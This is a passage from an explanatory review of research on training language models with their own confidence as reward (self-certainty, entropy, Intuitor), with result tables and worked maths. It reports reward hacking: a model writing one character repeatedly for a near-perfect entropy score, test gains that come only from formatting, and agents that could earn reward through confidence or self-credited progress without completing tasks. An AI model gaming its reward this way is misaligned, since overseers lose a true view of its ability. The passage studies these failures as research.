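| Qwen2.5-3B | 52.4 | 58.3 | 52.6 | 49.6 | 45.4 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 58.7 | 62.1 | 57.1 | 56.3 | 53.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | 59.1 | 57.1 | 52.2 | 51.8 | 52.2 |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 63.6 | 62.1 | 59.1 | 53.4 | 49.6 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Math | 53.2 | 63.0 | 64.6 | 65.6 | 67.0 |

Two models improved and then fell below their starting point. Two others got worse almost from the beginning, including the "Instruct" model, which its developers had already trained to follow instructions. Only the model with extensive training in mathematics kept improving.

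The other scores gave less consistent results. Training Qwen2.5-3B on average log-probability broke down within 20 updates, and training it on entropy broke down within 40. But over 80 updates with the entropy score, Qwen3-4B rose from 59.1% to 78.8% on MATH500 and fell from 50.0% to 30.8% on the harder AIME 2025 competition. The reported percentages imply only 26 AIME questions, so that fall is a difference of five questions.

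Zhao and colleagues had reported that Qwen2.5-3B stayed near its best accuracy for two full passes through the data, about 117 updates. The two papers report different results for the same model, dataset and score. Their experiments used different training software, and the instructions in *No Free Lunch* lack the line telling the model to stop after its final answer. Neither paper tests whether such details explain the difference. Zhao and colleagues say their method is sensitive to settings. On Qwen2.5-7B, a learning rate of three millionths made performance fall after a short rise, while one millionth worked.

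Entropy may be the riskier score. Zhao and colleagues used it to train Qwen2.5-1.5B, which already tended to repeat itself. After a few updates, the model wrote the same character over and over, whatever the question. Such a string gets a nearly perfect score because each next character is so easy to predict. On Qwen2.5-3B, training with entropy reached about the same peak performance as training with self-certainty, but performance then declined.

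### From too little confidence to too much

Zhang and colleagues attribute the rise and fall to a change from underconfidence to overconfidence. In one test question, the model had to find the remainder when a long polynomial is divided by $x^2 - 1$. Before training, Qwen3-1.7B found the right answer, $-13x + 3$, but then kept reconsidering whether to write it as $3 - 13x$ until it ran out of space. After 40 updates on the entropy score, it gave the right answer in a short solution. After 80, its solution was still short, but it computed 5 + 7 − 12 − 8 − 5 as −5 instead of −13 and answered $-5x + 3$ without checking.

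Their count of Qwen2.5-3B's answers separates formatting from mathematics. A test program marks an answer as correct only if the model puts it in a box, as instructed.

| | Start | 20 updates | 40 updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right and boxed | 260 | 288 | 261 |
| Right but not boxed | 31 | 1 | 0 |
| **All right answers** | **291** | **289** | **261** |

The paper gives the last total as 235, but its own counts add up to 261. The early gain of 28 marked answers came entirely from better formatting, while the number of right answers fell by two. By 40 updates, the model was also solving fewer problems. A test score can therefore rise without any improvement in the model's mathematics.

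The researchers suggest that the later decline comes from the loss of words such as "but", "wait" and "maybe", which often introduce a check or a new approach. These words tend to appear where the next token is uncertain, so a score that rewards certainty discourages them. In Qwen3-1.7B's answers, their frequency fell from 0.054 to 0.034 over 80 updates. The explanation fits Qwen3-4B less well, because the words' frequency was 0.044 after both 20 and 80 updates, while accuracy fell by almost five points in between. Losing these words may be one cause of the decline, or just a sign that answers are getting shorter.

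To find out which models benefit, the team also blended the weights of a base model with those of its instruction-trained version. Blends with an initial entropy of 0.49 or more improved clearly, while those with 0.44 or less hardly improved. This supports the idea that training on confidence helps models that start out uncertain. But blends with more of the instruction-trained model also follow instructions better from the start, so their smaller gains could be due to either lower entropy or better initial formatting.

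### Does training only sharpen existing preferences?

A natural explanation for all this is that the model learns nothing new about mathematics and only becomes more decisive about what it already prefers. The average log-probability score shows how. For answers of equal length, it ranks answers by their probability under the current model. A common form of policy update, the natural policy gradient, multiplies each answer's probability by $e^{\eta A(y)}$, where $\eta$ is the step size, and rescales the results to add up to 1. If the score is $\ln \pi(y)$, then

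$$\pi_{\text{new}}(y) \propto \pi(y)\,e^{\eta \ln \pi(y)} = \pi(y)^{1+\eta}$$

With $\eta = 1$, the update squares every probability and rescales the results to sum to 1. Suppose a model gives three answers with probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. After one update these are 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02, and after two they are 0.94, 0.06 and less than 0.001. Over the two updates, accuracy rises from 60% to 94% if the first answer is right, but falls from 30% to 6% if the second is. This training therefore raises accuracy on questions where the model's most probable answer is right and lowers it on the others.

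In this example, the distribution sharpens faster because the score depends on the policy. With an updating scorer, the exponent on the original probabilities goes from 1 to 2, 4 and 8, whereas with a frozen scorer it would go from 1 to 2, 3 and 4. GRPO removes this difference, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels out how far apart the scores are. With either scorer, the output that was most probable at the start eventually gets almost all the probability.

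Zhang and colleagues prove that all three of their scores reduce the entropy of a simplified policy. The proof for self-certainty follows the gradient of the score itself. Intuitor leaves that term out, so the proof doesn't strictly apply to it. In their experiments, however, entropy fell steadily with all three scores.

Majority voting is a simpler form of sharpening. The model answers a question several times, the most common final answer counts as correct, and GRPO rewards every response that agrees with it. The score is policy-dependent because the model's other answers determine it. Suppose the model gives the right result with probability 0.6 and one particular wrong result with probability 0.4. With seven answers, the right result wins the vote about 71% of the time. If the probabilities are reversed, the wrong result wins just as often.

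In the first table, voting did as well as verified answers on mathematics, which is strong evidence that sharpening alone could provide much of the benefit of verification on these problems. Voting also stops updating the model once all seven answers agree, because they all get the same score. Self-certainty differs even between answers that agree, so training on it keeps pushing the model to become more confident. But voting works only if a program can tell whether two answers are the same, which is easy for numbers and hard for essays.

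Other results fit the sharpening account. Intuitor failed to raise the near-zero accuracy of an untuned three-billion-parameter Llama model, and Zhao and colleagues suggest the model was not prepared for the chat format. If a model almost never produces a good answer, there is little to sharpen. Incomplete or confusing questions can likewise make a model more confident in repetitive text.

The evidence against simple sharpening comes mainly from changes in behaviour. When Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on programming problems, it first learned to write valid code and later began to explain its plan before writing. Its answers became longer and more detailed, whereas sharpening might be expected to make them more uniform. They also measured how much the answers to a question varied in correctness, and found no clear sign that Intuitor reduced this variation more than verified training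 did.

These findings count against the crude account in which the model just repeats its most likely answer. But the training may still be bringing out habits the model acquired earlier, including planning before writing code. Training on verified answers may do much the same. Zhang and colleagues cite Yang Yue and others, who found that it makes models right more often on the first try but no more likely to find a right answer in many tries. Checking against an answer key can still catch confident mistakes, which scoring by the model's own confidence can't do.

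### Where outside information comes back in

Yang and colleagues warn that a reward becomes more vulnerable to shared errors and exploitation as it depends less on independent evidence. Several recent methods therefore combine the model's own score with an outside check. The simplest method alternates between the two. Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B for one pass on self-certainty, then one on verified answers. The model reached 67.2% on MATH500, compared with 64.4% after two passes on verified answers. Averaging the advantages from the two rewards at every update gave no such benefit.

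*Generalizable Dense Reward for Long-Horizon Robotic Tasks* (Yong, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) applied self-certainty to simulated household robots. At each step, the robot chooses one of 20 actions, and self-certainty measures how concentrated its probabilities are across these actions. The robots had already learned from demonstrations, and they still received a large reward for completing the task. Adding self-certainty raised success from 65.2% to 69.2% at fetching objects, and from 79.7% to 89.7% at finding objects by their use, such as "something I can sit on".

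The full system, VLLR, uses more outside information. A language model divides each task into subgoals, using a description of the whole building, and a model that interprets images estimates the robot's progress. These estimates train only the initial value function, during the first 200,000 of up to 50 million steps. With the estimates but without self-certainty, success rates were 68.0% and 89.0%, compared with 70.7% and 90.1% for the full system. Either self-certainty or the progress estimates alone therefore gave most of the gain.

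Too much weight on self-certainty made the robots forget what they had learned, and their performance collapsed. A bonus for confidence could easily outweigh the reward for success. If a robot gives one action a probability of 0.9 and divides the rest evenly, its self-certainty is about 2. Yong and colleagues multiplied self-certainty by 0.1 and success by 10, so without discounting, 50 confident steps would earn as much as completing the task. A robot could then get more reward by being confident for longer. This didn't happen in the reported tests, where the robots generally finished faster.

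A model can also judge its progress instead of its confidence. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *RetroAgent*, trained language models to do household tasks in a text world, shop on a simulated website, and play two puzzle games. After each run, the model reads the whole trajectory and estimates how much of the task it completed, as a number $\phi(\tau)$ from 0 to 1. The intrinsic reward for a run at task $x$ is

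$$R_{\text{int}}(\tau) = \max\big(0,\ \phi(\tau) - \Phi_x\big)$$

where $\Phi_x$ is the highest success rate that any earlier group of runs achieved on that task. Suppose the agent finds the right product but doesn't buy it, and rates this as 0.6. If its best success rate so far is 0.25, it gets a bonus of 0.35. Once it has succeeded in three quarters of a group of runs, the same failed purchase earns nothing. The score of a trajectory thus depends on the agent's past performance as well as on its own judgement.

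RetroAgent uses information from outside the model. The environment reports whether each run succeeded, and RetroAgent uses that result to set an external reward and to calculate the success rate in $\Phi_x$. In one version, the model learns the outcome before it rates the run, and also sees an earlier run with the opposite outcome. In the other, it has to predict the outcome and gets a reward for being right.

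With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the second version succeeded in 82.3% of shopping tasks and 38.3% of Sokoban puzzles, in which the player pushes boxes into place. GRPO with only the external reward succeeded in 66.9% and 11.2%. RetroAgent also stores written lessons from earlier runs and retrieves them for similar tasks, so these totals don't show how much the progress score contributed. The score has the least protection on the hardest tasks, because $\Phi_x$ stays at 0 until the agent first succeeds, and until then any progress the agent credits itself with counts in full.
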